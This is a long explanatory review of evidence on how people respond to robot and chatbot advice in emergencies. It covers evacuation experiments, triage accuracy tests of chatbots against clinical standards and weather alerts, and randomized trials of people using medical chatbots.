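A rival theory predicts that people will abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. This is one form of algorithm aversion, the tendency to rely less on an algorithm than on human judgement even when the algorithm performs better. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) notes that other studies find the reverse, known as algorithm appreciation, and that people resist algorithms less when they keep some control over the decision. Chatbot users always keep that control. A mistake can also put them off only if they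 notice it, and most people who ask a chatbot about an evacuation have never seen it give wrong evacuation advice.

People lost trust in a robot guide after it made a mistake in a virtual evacuation. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) asked online participants to find the exit of a maze under time pressure, with or without a robot guide, and then to do the same in a different maze. When the robot had performed badly in the first round, self-reported trust in it dropped by 53%, and trust closely matched people's decisions about whether to use it.

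### The 2016 fire evacuation experiment

Much of the same team got a very different result when they staged an emergency in a real building. Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) report in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* that all 26 people in the main experiment followed a robot's directions during a fake fire, although half of them had seen it fail minutes earlier.

Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes an experiment in which a robot labeled "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side led each volunteer to a conference room. Most of the volunteers were college students, and none knew the experiment's real purpose. A researcher secretly controlled the robot, which took half of the volunteers straight to the conference room but first went into the wrong room and circled twice with the others.

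Each volunteer then closed the door, filled in a survey and read a magazine article while the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteer opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, now lit up in red. Its arms pointed to an exit at the back of the building, away from the doorway the volunteer had come in through, which was marked with exit signs.

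The researchers had expected people who had seen the robot fail not to follow it. But their sample was small. Wagner reports 13 people for each version of the robot in *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*. Even if one in five people in the same situation would refuse to follow a robot they had seen fail, all 13 people in a group would still follow it about 5% of the time. So the result rules out widespread refusal, but not refusal by a sizeable minority.

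The team then tested less reliable robots on groups of five or six people. In one version, the robot stopped moving and an experimenter announced that it had broken down, but people still followed it in the emergency. In another, it pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people did not leave by the safe way they had come in. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, the team could stop people from following the robot only by having it make mistakes during the emergency itself. Even then, some people followed it.

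This does not prove that people over-trust machines in emergencies. In the main experiment, the robot pointed to a real exit, so following it was not clearly a mistake. A robot built for evacuations might well have information about a fire blocking the other way. Only the dark-room version tested whether people would follow plainly bad advice, and it had very few participants. Wagner also doesn't describe a version with an alarm and no robot, although evacuees usually leave by the door they came in.

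The volunteers may not have believed the fire was real, since Wagner reports that they gave the emergency low scores for realism. According to the Monitor, the team suggested that people may have followed the robot to be polite or because they thought they had to in order to finish the experiment. Wagner also describes a later experiment that partly addresses these doubts, because the students didn't know they were taking part in one. When a robot with an excuse asked them to let it through a secure door, 80% did. Fifteen students later said they had considered that it might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of them had still let it in.

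The experiment is also weak evidence that people will override official guidance. According to Wagner, most of the volunteers didn't notice the exit sign because they were focused on the robot, so they weren't choosing to ignore it. If the same thing happens with chatbots, the greater danger may be that people never look at the county's alert page, and telling them to trust it more wouldn't fix that.

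People forgave the real robot's mistakes but not the virtual one's. Georgia Tech Research Institute reports that the team suggested an explanation: the real robot became an "authority figure" under the time pressure of an emergency. But encounters with real and virtual robots differ in many ways besides the fear people feel, and the experiments don't separate the effects of these differences.

A later virtual evacuation shows how much a robot's method of guidance matters. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) compared a robot that escorted people to an exit with a series of stationary robots that pointed the way.

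| Share of people who followed | Robot escorted them | Robots pointed the way |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier mistake, no crowd | 75% | 27% |
| Earlier mistake, no crowd | 60% | 19% |
| No earlier mistake, crowd running the other way | 45% | 2% |
| Earlier mistake, crowd running the other way | Under 12% | 3% |

Fewer people followed the robot when a crowd ran the other way than when the robot had made a mistake earlier. This fits the research on milling, in which people look to others before acting. A chatbot can give directions but can't accompany people, so it is probably more like the robots that pointed than those that led the way.

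### Language models under time pressure

The best recent experiment on time pressure and chatbots measured how well people reasoned, not whether they followed bad advice. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) had 393 people play city council members deciding whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water it had contaminated. Participants had seven documents of mixed quality and either 10 or 30 minutes to write an essay explaining their decision. Some could use a chatbot from the start, some only near the end and some not at all.

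With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot only at the start scored an average of 3.80, those who had it throughout scored 3.49, and those without it scored 2.75. With 30 minutes, the pattern reversed, and people who began on their own tended to do better. So using a chatbot first can be sensible when time is short. But this chatbot had all the documents loaded in advance, and when Zhi and colleagues tested it, they found no case of it misrepresenting them. A chatbot asked about a new evacuation order may never have received it. People in the different groups also rated their own thinking similarly, so they may not notice when a chatbot is making their reasoning worse.

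Choi and colleagues measured how far AI advice changes decisions when people aren't in a hurry. They asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension among eleven products, then showed them either a cautious or an aggressive recommendation from a GPT-4 model. About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried through to people's final choices. Of the 81% who changed anything, nearly all moved towards the advice, but on average only about halfway. In an emergency, people either evacuate or stay, so the same partial influence might change some people's decisions completely and leave others' unchanged.

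As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have put people under threat and given them wrong emergency advice from a chatbot alongside a correct official warning. Choi and colleagues also did not compare AI advice with a human expert's. The closest substitutes for an official warning are Skitka's gauges and the exit signs in the robot experiment. Skitka's experimenters promised students that the gauges were always right, an assurance no real authority can give, but the students still followed most of the automated aid's wrong instructions. Chatbots could have a stronger effect than the older aids because their answers are fluent and sound confident. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this concern plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

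### Disaster messages from AI

In *Tailoring Generative AI Chatbots for Multiethnic Communities in Disaster Preparedness Communication*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2024) had 441 Black, Hispanic and white Florida residents talk to chatbots built on GPT-4 about preparing for hurricanes. They varied whether the chatbot's tone was formal or informal and whether it tailored its messages to the person's cultural background.

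People found the informal chatbots friendlier, but rated chatbots as more credible when the tone was formal or the messages fitted their culture. Those who found a chatbot more credible were also more inclined to seek and share disaster information and felt better prepared. The evidence for this last link is weaker because Zhao and colleagues could assign the chatbot's tone but not how credible people found it. People who were already keen to prepare may have been more likely to believe the chatbot.

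The effect of tone is worrying for calibrated trust because a formal tone makes an answer more believable whether or not it is right. A chatbot can use the same tone for a correct evacuation zone and an invented one. But the experiment was about preparing for a future hurricane and measured intentions. It didn't test whether a formal chatbot could persuade someone to ignore an evacuation order.

Cheng's *Building trust in AI during crises* reports a survey in the United States and Britain in which people trusted an organization's crisis messages more when it disclosed that it had used AI, especially if the message mentioned human oversight. Cheng doesn't give the size of the effect. The result is more relevant to a county that drafts its alerts with AI than to a resident asking ChatGPT, since usually no human reviews a chatbot's answer.

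### How closely staged danger resembles the real thing

Experiments can't reproduce the most important part of an emergency, the belief that one might die. Wagner (2021) argues that the fight-or-flight response, which strongly affects how evacuees decide, starts only when people think they may be in danger. But volunteers know they are in an experiment, and ethics boards rightly object to frightening them so badly that they might hurt themselves in a panic. On a campus, people also soon hear that the fire is fake. Wagner's team got mixed results when it tried to confirm its virtual experiments with physical ones.

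Virtual reality may help researchers stage more convincing emergencies. In an experiment by Holbrook and colleagues, a robot makes two obvious navigation errors on a tour of a virtual university building. Then a shooting begins, and the robot gives bad advice while other people escape through nearby exits. In a comparison group, the robot switches itself off, which shows what people do without its advice. The researchers report that participants take the attack seriously and behave much as people did in earlier studies with physical robots. But those earlier emergencies were staged too, so the similarity doesn't show that people would behave this way in a real attack. The team is also adding suits that use electrical stimulation to make simulated injuries hurt.

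The lack of real danger could bias the results in either direction. Volunteers lose nothing by following a bad guide, which probably makes them more compliant than they would be with their lives at stake. But they are also calmer than real evacuees and better able to notice a sign or a contradiction. The percentages from these experiments are therefore poor estimates of how many people would follow a chatbot in a disaster. The finding that people often don't look at the better source is more likely to hold in a real emergency, because it appeared among students, professional pilots and evacuees in a smoke-filled hallway.

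Most of these experiments also gave people only seconds or minutes to decide, usually alone. Many real warnings leave time for milling, as the one in Berkeley did. The results probably apply better to someone who asks a chatbot when smoke is already in the hallway than to a family with an afternoon to decide whether to leave.

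## Tests of chatbot answers against triage standards and weather alerts

Some researchers test chatbots without human participants. They give the chatbot cases with known right answers and count how often its replies match. These tests measure the advice a person might receive, but not what the person would do with it. Medical tests usually use vignettes, which are short written descriptions of imaginary patients, and clinicians decide beforehand what each patient should do. For weather, the right answers can come from real government alerts.

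The medical tests score the disposition a chatbot recommends, meaning the course of action for the patient, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Under-triage means recommending care that is less urgent than the patient needs, and over-triage means recommending care that is more urgent.

### The ChatGPT Health test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool for health questions, on 7 January 2026, and researchers in New York began testing it two days later. For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 scenarios, from a sore throat to a suspected blood clot in the leg. Each had one version with only symptoms and medical history and another that added measurements such as blood tests. The team then made 16 variants of each of these 60 versions, producing 960 responses, by changing the patient's race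 and sex, adding an obstacle such as a lack of transport, or adding someone else's opinion of how serious the problem was.

The chatbot was asked to answer each message with a single letter: A for monitoring at home, B for seeing a doctor in the next few weeks, C for seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or D for going to the emergency room now. Three physicians had independently chosen the right letter using clinical guidelines. They accepted either of two neighbouring letters for half of the vignettes, and the main results come from the other half, which had only one right answer.

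| Right answer | Vignettes | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: monitor at home | 8 | 35.2% | Not possible | 64.8% |
| B: doctor within weeks | 8 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| C: doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| D: emergency room now | 4 | 48.4% | 51.6% | Not possible |

Most of the over-triage was mild. When people could have stayed at home, ChatGPT Health usually advised them to see a doctor at some point, and it never advised them to go to the emergency room. But when it was given only symptoms, which is all most people at home have, it recommended home monitoring in only 3 of the 64 replies where that was correct.

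Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested remarks such as a friend's assurance that the problem was nothing serious. In borderline vignettes, 13.3% of replies shifted to a different level of urgency when a remark was added, compared with 3.3% without one. The abstract attributes this to family or friends playing symptoms down, but some of the remarks were false alarms. Of the 40 shifts, eight of which happened without any remark, only 21 were towards less urgent care. Of the 32 shifts that followed a remark, 30 stayed within what the physicians considered acceptable. In clear-cut urgent and emergency cases, the paper's supplement shows slightly less under-triage with a remark than without one, but the difference could easily be chance. A relative's reassurance therefore seems to matter mainly in cases where clinicians could also disagree.

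The team also checked when ChatGPT Health displayed a banner linking to a crisis line for users who mentioned suicidal thoughts. The banner appeared for only four of 14 vignettes, and it was no more reliable in the more serious ones. In one case, adding normal test results to the message made the banner disappear.

### What lies behind the 51.6%

The emergency figure comes entirely from four vignettes, two about an asthma attack and two about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin. For each condition, one vignette included measurements and the other did not. Each vignette had 16 variants, which gave 64 responses in total. Of these, 33 recommended care that was not urgent enough, and 28 of those 33 were for asthma.

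The asthma patient had been wheezing for 12 hours and had used a rescue inhaler four times with only partial relief. ChatGPT Health mentioned the warning signs in its explanations but gave more weight to reassuring signs, such as the patient's ability to speak in full sentences. It usually recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

The 16 variants make the sample look larger than it is. A peer reviewer pointed out in the paper's published review file that changing details such as race barely affected the replies, so the model "isn't truly being stress tested 960 times". Sending 32 versions of the same asthma case mostly shows that the chatbot consistently makes the same mistake.

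The rate depended heavily on which emergencies were tested. Without asthma, it would have been 5 of 32, or 16%. After the first round of reviews, the team added four textbook emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), bacterial meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency room in all 128 responses to these cases, and including them would have put the rate at 33 of 192, or 17%.

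Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that the chatbot recognizes classic emergencies but fails when the urgency depends on how a condition is developing. Their results fit this explanation, but they would need to test many more conditions to establish it.

### How the answer format changes the result

An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study's design did not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT usually go. The researchers told the chatbot to use only the information provided and to choose a letter even if it would normally ask questions first.

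Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much this matters. ChatGPT Health wasn't available in their region, Australia, so they gave the original 60 vignettes to six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They used one variant of each vignette and presented it in four formats:

- The original message, answered with a letter.
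- The original wording without the answer instructions, answered in free text.
- A version rewritten to sound like a patient, answered in free text.
- The same rewritten version, answered with a letter.

On the four emergency vignettes, the models under-triaged 17% of the time with the original message. With the rewritten message, the rate was 50% in free text and 21% when the models had to answer with a letter. The rate was 35% with the original message when only its answer instructions were removed. The table shows how many replies recommended going to the emergency room, alongside ChatGPT Health's results from the first study. Two language models scored the free text, and cells show a range where their scores differed.

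| Case | ChatGPT Health, original message | Six models, original message | Six models, rewritten, free text | Six models, rewritten, letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma with measurements | 3 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 7–8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 1 of 16 | 4 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis with measurements | 11 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 16 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 3–6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
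| Under-triage overall | 51.6% | 16.7% | 50.0% | 20.8% |

The free-text replies did worse largely because the scale has no level for same-day care. For the ketoacidosis case without measurements, the models typically told the patient to test their blood sugar and ketones at once, to see someone that day, and to go to the emergency room if the readings were high or they had no way to test. Fraile Navarro and colleagues had told the scorers to judge the main recommendation and ignore its conditions. "See someone today" is more urgent than C but less urgent than D, and the scorers usually chose C, which counts as a missed emergency. Every free-text miss was of this kind.

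Such a reply could delay treatment, depending on how the patient reads it. Someone with no ketone test who followed the whole reply would correctly go to the emergency room. Someone who stopped reading at "today" might book an evening appointment. Neither a single letter nor a test that ends after one reply can represent both outcomes. About 60% of all the free-text replies made the next step depend on something the patient had yet to check or report, and 37% asked a direct question.

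The format affected accuracy across all 60 vignettes much less than it affected the emergency rate. Accuracy was 81.8% with the original message, 78.7% with rewritten messages and free text, and 84.4% with rewritten messages and a letter. The emergency rate is more sensitive to format because it depends on so few cases.

Some of the disagreement is medical. A physician on Fraile Navarro's team reviewed a sample of replies without seeing the scores and rated 20 of 23 as safe. The physician disputed that the emergency room was the only defensible answer for an asthma patient who could still speak in full sentences. But the three physicians who set the original answers had agreed closely, and guidelines supported their answers.

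Fraile Navarro and colleagues first tested five models on scenarios they had written themselves. When answering by letter, three of the models chose emergency care for an asthma attack in at most 24% of replies, but they recommended it every time in free text. The researchers concluded that more natural conversation largely solved the problem. They no longer make that general claim, because free-text answers did worse than letter answers when they repeated the test with the original vignettes.

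### Which findings hold up

The 51.6% figure is not a usable estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies because it depends too heavily on two conditions and one format. But Fraile Navarro and colleagues haven't shown that the misses are just a scoring problem. As they acknowledge, each format produced a new reply, so the advice may have changed along with the scoring. Their closest comparison with ChatGPT Health is also very small, with only four emergency vignettes in their basic form, of which it missed one.

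Triage accuracy depends on the product as well as the format. In *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) sent the same 960 messages to OpenEvidence, a service for physicians that looks up medical sources before answering. It under-triaged 12.5% of the emergencies, compared with 51.6% for ChatGPT Health. Both products received the same messages, so the required letter can't explain this gap. OpenEvidence over-triaged 68.0% of the cases suitable for home care, only slightly more than ChatGPT Health, so its lower miss rate didn't come simply from treating every case as more urgent.

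The asthma finding also holds up in part. When the vignette gave only symptoms, ChatGPT Health usually recommended something less urgent than emergency care, as did most replies from the six models in the replication, whatever the format. If the original physicians judged that case correctly, the weakness is not unique to ChatGPT Health. The reply to the study didn't test the finding on crisis banners, which doesn't depend on how anyone scores free text.

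All of the ChatGPT Health results come from three days in January 2026, when it ran on the small model gpt-5-mini. OpenAI has released several newer models since. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* says the team plans to test updated versions.

### Tests of newer models

Later tests have covered more models and more kinds of emergency, and most have found much lower rates of under-triage. Their rates are not directly comparable because the cases, scales and formats differ.

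| Test | What it tested | How the chatbot answered | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | 15 chatbots on psychiatric cases, mostly in March 2026 | One of four levels | 5.5% |
| Xiao and colleagues | Three chatbots on respiratory questions, July 2026 | Free text, scored by physicians | 8%, 16% and 22% |
| Hua and colleagues | 11 models on general medical cases | Free text, scored by GPT-5.5 | 9.8% to 56.9% |

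The test closest to everyday use is by Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*. They typed 150 questions into the public websites of ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1. The chatbots replied in free text instead of having to choose a letter. Respiratory physicians, rather than an automated system, scored the replies against a range of acceptable answers for each question, without knowing which chatbot had written them. Of the 50 questions that described emergencies, ChatGPT under-triaged four, Gemini eight and Grok eleven.

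Xiao and colleagues also repeated every question in a new conversation several days later. The two replies were clinically consistent for 94.0% of questions with ChatGPT, 89.3% with Gemini and 84.7% with Grok. Two neighbours who ask the same chatbot the same question may therefore get different advice.

Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, found that 763 of 786 wrong answers (97%) recommended more urgent care than the case needed. The chatbots missed 23 of 415 emergencies, each time recommending assessment within 24 to 48 hours instead of immediately. Chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to over-triage more. All of them ranked the cases in a broadly similar order of urgency, so they differed mainly in where they set the boundaries between levels.

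The chatbots also rated their own confidence, but the ratings were almost useless to a patient trying to judge whether an answer was right. The chatbots reported high confidence in 95.6% of answers, including all 23 missed emergencies.

This test was easier than real life because each message contained every fact needed to judge the case. The median message was 564 words long, more than most people in a crisis would type. Xiao's questions were shorter but still complete enough for a physician to judge. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) examined what happens when facts are missing by splitting 500 cases into stages. A chatbot might first see only that someone feels dizzy, and at that point it should ask for more information.

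When a case called for more information, only 19.0% of the models' replies gave priority to getting it. A short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented raised this to 33.5%. Most of the other replies recommended non-urgent care before the patient had finished describing the problem. Some included questions, but only after several paragraphs of advice and warnings, where a dizzy person might not reach them. GPT-5.5 helped build the cases and scored the replies. Two human reviewers agreed with its scoring on 95% and 85% of a sample, so the broad pattern is probably sound, but small differences between models mean little.

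Overall accuracy figures should be read with care because they depend on the mix of cases. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, six models achieved 89.11% accuracy on 50 vignettes, half of which were emergencies. A program that always recommended the emergency room would have scored 50% on those vignettes and 13% on the 30 clear-cut ChatGPT Health vignettes, without missing an emergency in either set.

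### Triage tools and real patients

Accuracy can look much lower on hospital records. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* compared seven models from 2025 with physicians' decisions on 39,375 patients at a Greek hospital. The best models chose the same urgency level as the physicians 61.7% of the time. These patients had already decided to come to hospital, so the comparison doesn't show whether a chatbot would have told them to come.

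*Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues, 2026) searched for studies in which real patients had used an AI triage tool in primary care. The search ran to November 2025 and found only four. All four tested symptom checkers that follow fixed rules or decision trees, and none tested generative AI. Under-triage ranged from 2% to 17.2%, and over-triage from 8% to 29%.

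Part of that range comes from different definitions. The study with the 2% figure counted only missed urgent cases that could have led to harm. The samples behind the rates were also smaller than they look, since only 126 of the 4,456 respondents in a Dutch study had a nurse's assessment to compare with the app's advice. None of the four studies measured harm to patients directly. The review therefore can't show whether chatbots are safer or more dangerous than these older tools, and it provides almost no measure of how safe chatbots are for real primary care patients. People may also leave out symptoms when talking to a chatbot or misread its reply, as randomized trials have found.

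### Replaying real weather alerts

Weather tests avoid one difficulty of medical ones, because the National Weather Service either had an alert in force or it didn't. Fadurudeen recorded alerts and weather conditions for 61 US cities in late October 2026 and saved them as fixed cases that he could run repeatedly. He built 69 cases with an active alert, and 32 controls without one to see whether the assistant would raise needless alarms.

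His assistant was built for questions about preparing for severe weather. It looks up the user's location, fetches the current conditions and the headlines of any alerts, and passes them to a Claude model. The model then writes its advice and rates the severity of the situation from "none" to "extreme". Fadurudeen compared five versions:

- The full assistant, with alerts and detailed instructions.
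- Alerts with neutral instructions.
- No alerts, with the same neutral instructions.
- No alerts, with an added instruction to admit that it can't see them and to point to official sources.
- A plain question to the model about how to prepare in a given place, with no weather data or instructions.

The 26 falsely reassuring replies (37.7% of 69) all came from the version with no alerts and neutral instructions. Neither version with alerts produced any. The falsely reassuring replies described calm conditions or no immediate threat, but no reply in any version stated outright that there was no alert.

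Of the 69 replies from the version without alerts and with neutral instructions, 26 gave false reassurance, 19 dealt with the wrong hazard, and seven played the alert down. Only 17 responded properly to the danger that the alert described.

Telling the model to disclose that it couldn't see live alerts did not reduce false reassurance, which appeared in 31 of 69 replies (44.9%). The increase from 37.7% could be due to chance. Fadurudeen classed only 12 replies as disclosures, and even these may not all have been safe, because they could include replies that also reassured the user. The plain question produced no false reassurance, but only because the model always asked what the user was preparing for.

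Access to alerts prevented false reassurance but not needless alarm. With neutral instructions, the assistant rated the situation above "none" in 28 of the 32 cases with no alert (87.5%), though nearly all of these ratings were "minor" and only one was "moderate". Adding a sentence telling the model to say plainly when there were no alerts and not to invent urgency cut the false alarms to 10 of 32. The full assistant raised none, and removing that sentence from its instructions produced only one, so something else in its longer instructions must also have prevented false alarms.

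Because Fadurudeen alone graded the replies, the results depend heavily on his judgement. He first judged that 9.1% of the full assistant's replies gave false reassurance. He then wrote more detailed categories, under which the figure fell to zero. He explains the change and has released the replies, but a second grader might have classified some of them differently. His automated keyword search could not replace manual grading because it missed 53 of the 57 falsely reassuring replies.

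The alerts he ran through Claude Sonnet 4.6 all came from one week. The cases included almost no tornado, hurricane, heat or wildfire alerts and none that the Weather Service rated "extreme". His computer was asleep for 77% of the recording period, so he probably missed many short-lived warnings, such as those for flash floods. A chatbot that can search the web might do better than his version without alerts, if it runs a search and finds a current page. The 37.7% is therefore best read as evidence that the problem is real and common when alerts are missing, not as a measure of how often ChatGPT or Gemini gives false reassurance in a hurricane. Journalists found a similar gap when they asked the California fire agency's own chatbot about evacuations.

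### Weighing missed warnings against needless alarms

Percentages hide how many people each kind of error affects, because most days have no warning. Suppose people ask a weather assistant 10,000 questions, 1% of them during an active warning. That makes 100 questions during a warning and 9,900 on quiet days. Applying Fadurudeen's rates gives these results:

| Version of the assistant | False reassurance during a warning (of 100) | Any alarm on a quiet day (of 9,900) | Alarm rated "moderate" or higher (of 9,900) |
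|---|---|---|---|
| No alerts, neutral instructions | 38 | 9,590 | 4,640 |
| No alerts, told to disclose this | 45 | 9,900 | 4,640 |
| Alerts, neutral instructions | 0 | 8,660 | 310 |
| Alerts, detailed instructions | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without alerts, the assistant does badly on both reassurance and alarm. Fadurudeen measured reassurance from the wording and alarm from the separate severity rating, so an answer can reassure people in its text and still rate the risk "minor". The rating is above "none" on nearly every quiet day, so it doesn't help people tell whether a warning is in force.

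Adding the alerts reduces both kinds of error. But with neutral instructions, false alarms would still far outnumber real ones. Even if the assistant raised an alarm for all 100 questions asked during a warning, only about 1 alarm in 90 would be real. If only alarms rated "moderate" or higher were counted, and the assistant still caught every warning, about 1 in 4 would be real.

The zeros in the bottom row come from only 66 graded alert cases and 32 controls, so the true rates could plausibly be as high as about 5% for false reassurance and 11% for needless alarms. At those rates, around five people would be falsely reassured and more than 1,000 would be needlessly alarmed.

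On the morning of a tsunami warning, far more than 1% of questions would come from people in danger. If half of the 10,000 questions did, the assistant with no alerts and neutral instructions would falsely reassure about 1,880 people.

A developer deciding how cautious to make an assistant may still have to trade missed warnings against needless alarms. If 1% of 10,000 people need a warning, one percentage point of missed warnings affects one person, while one percentage point of needless alarms affects 99. A developer who adds the two error rates is therefore treating one missed warning as equal to 99 needless alarms. That weight could be reasonable for minor coastal flooding but far too low for a tornado. The harm from a needless alarm is also uncertain. Fadurudeen cites one study that linked false-alarm rates to how people responded to tornado warnings, and another that found fears of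 a "cry wolf" effect may be exaggerated.

The trade-off between missed emergencies and false alarms is sharper for medical chatbots. When Hua and colleagues tested models with the short instruction, GPT-5.5 missed 9.8% of the cases needing urgent care and wrongly recommended urgent care in 16.5% of the others. A model listed as Gemini Pro missed 37.3% but wrongly escalated only 6.0%. If 1% of 10,000 people with symptoms needed urgent care, GPT-5.5 would catch about 27 more cases than Gemini Pro but send about 1,040 more people for urgent care unnecessarily, or 38 for each extra case caught. The extra referrals might be justified for a suspected stroke, but clinics and emergency rooms would have to see all of those people.

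## Randomized trials with people seeking medical advice

Even an accurate chatbot can't help someone who leaves out the most important symptom or ignores the reply. Randomized trials can test the whole exchange, from the person's first message to what they do afterwards. Researchers assign people to a chatbot at random, so a later difference between the groups is probably due to the chatbot rather than to who chooses to use one.

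### The Oxford trial

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 UK adults to respond to medical scenarios as though they had happened at home. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain), and revised each one until they agreed on the right level of care. Participants chose between self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department and an ambulance. They also listed the medical conditions behind their choice, and this answer counted as correct if it named at least one condition from a list by four other doctors.

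One group used GPT-4o, another used Llama 3, and a third used Command R+, which searches the web before replying. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home. Most used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service (NHS) site. The trial therefore partly compares chatbots with official guidance, though it didn't isolate the NHS site, and some searches may have returned AI summaries. Each group gave 600 answers, at most two per person.

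| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one while talking to a person | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Person's final answer names one | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right disposition | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Person using the model chooses it | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% |

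On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in under 34.5%. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of people using the models, so at most about 48% of its answers included a relevant condition.

The trial found no significant difference between the groups for dispositions. Across all four groups, people chose correctly 43.0% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing, and every group tended to choose less urgent care than the scenario required. With 600 answers per group, the trial could have missed a real difference of a few percentage points but probably not a large one.

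In an emergency, deciding where to seek care matters more than identifying the condition, because someone who calls an ambulance for a blood clot in the lung will get help whether or not they know its name. So the trial is better evidence that these chatbots didn't help people decide where to go than that they made those decisions worse.

Nobody in the trial was ill, and each participant earned £2.25. Bean and colleagues acknowledge that the trial therefore lacked the urgency and stress of a life-threatening illness. But participants had an advantage over real patients, because they could read a plain-language description of all the important symptoms.

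### Where the information was lost

On average, the three models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when given the scenario directly and 68.6% of the time when a person described it to them. People named a relevant condition in under 34.5% of their final answers, so the larger drop came after the chatbot had replied.

Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the person's first message gave only part of the information the model needed. Seven of those 16 people mentioned more symptoms later. Others asked narrow questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited what the model was likely to consider. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this problem the preformulation gap: most tests of medical chatbots begin after somebody has put the patient's problem into clear words,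 but real patients have to do that themselves.

The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, a model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the person supplied more detail. In another, the model focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the problem. One model recommended calling an incomplete US phone number and, in the same conversation, Australia's emergency number. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage in very similar words, but the chatbot advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

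People then had to choose among correct and incorrect suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were correct. People's final answers listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than picking at random from the chatbot's suggestions.

That explains part of the second loss, but the trial can't show why people left out a correct suggestion on their screen. Some may not have believed it. One participant seems to have withheld symptoms on purpose to check the chatbot's suggestions against them. Another relied on the chatbot because "the AI seemed pretty confident". A chatbot's confidence is a poor guide, since the ones Weilnhammer and colleagues tested reported high confidence every time they missed an emergency.

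Bean and colleagues also repeated the trial with GPT-4o playing the patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right disposition in 57.3%, well above the human results. Their scores also poorly predicted which scenarios real people found difficult. A developer who tests a chatbot only on simulated patients could therefore miss problems real users have.

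### Whether newer models would change the result

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, so all three models are now old. The researchers expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether users would benefit.

Better models may help people choose dispositions more than they help them name conditions. The models alone already named conditions correctly 94.9% of the time, so more medical knowledge could hardly have improved that task, though better questions and clearer replies could have improved it a lot. The three models alone chose the correct disposition only 56.3% of the time, so people who copied them would still have been wrong in more than four cases out of ten. Newer models don't automatically choose dispositions better. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* found no overall improvement across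 16 ChatGPT models tested alone, though some of the 2026 models in the previous section missed few emergencies.

A Google trial, *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), tested whether a chatbot can get better information out of people. Between June 2025 and April 2026, it randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to one of five chatbots built on Gemini. The participants described their own symptoms. One chatbot let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do, and the other four drew out more information before giving a final list of possible diagnoses.

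Chatbots that led the interview were about 28% more accurate on average than the one that followed the user's lead. In roughly three-quarters of cases, their lists of five possible diagnoses included the one a clinician had given the participant. The comparison relies on participants reporting that diagnosis correctly. Some participants had also received the diagnosis before the conversation began, which may have helped them describe their symptoms.

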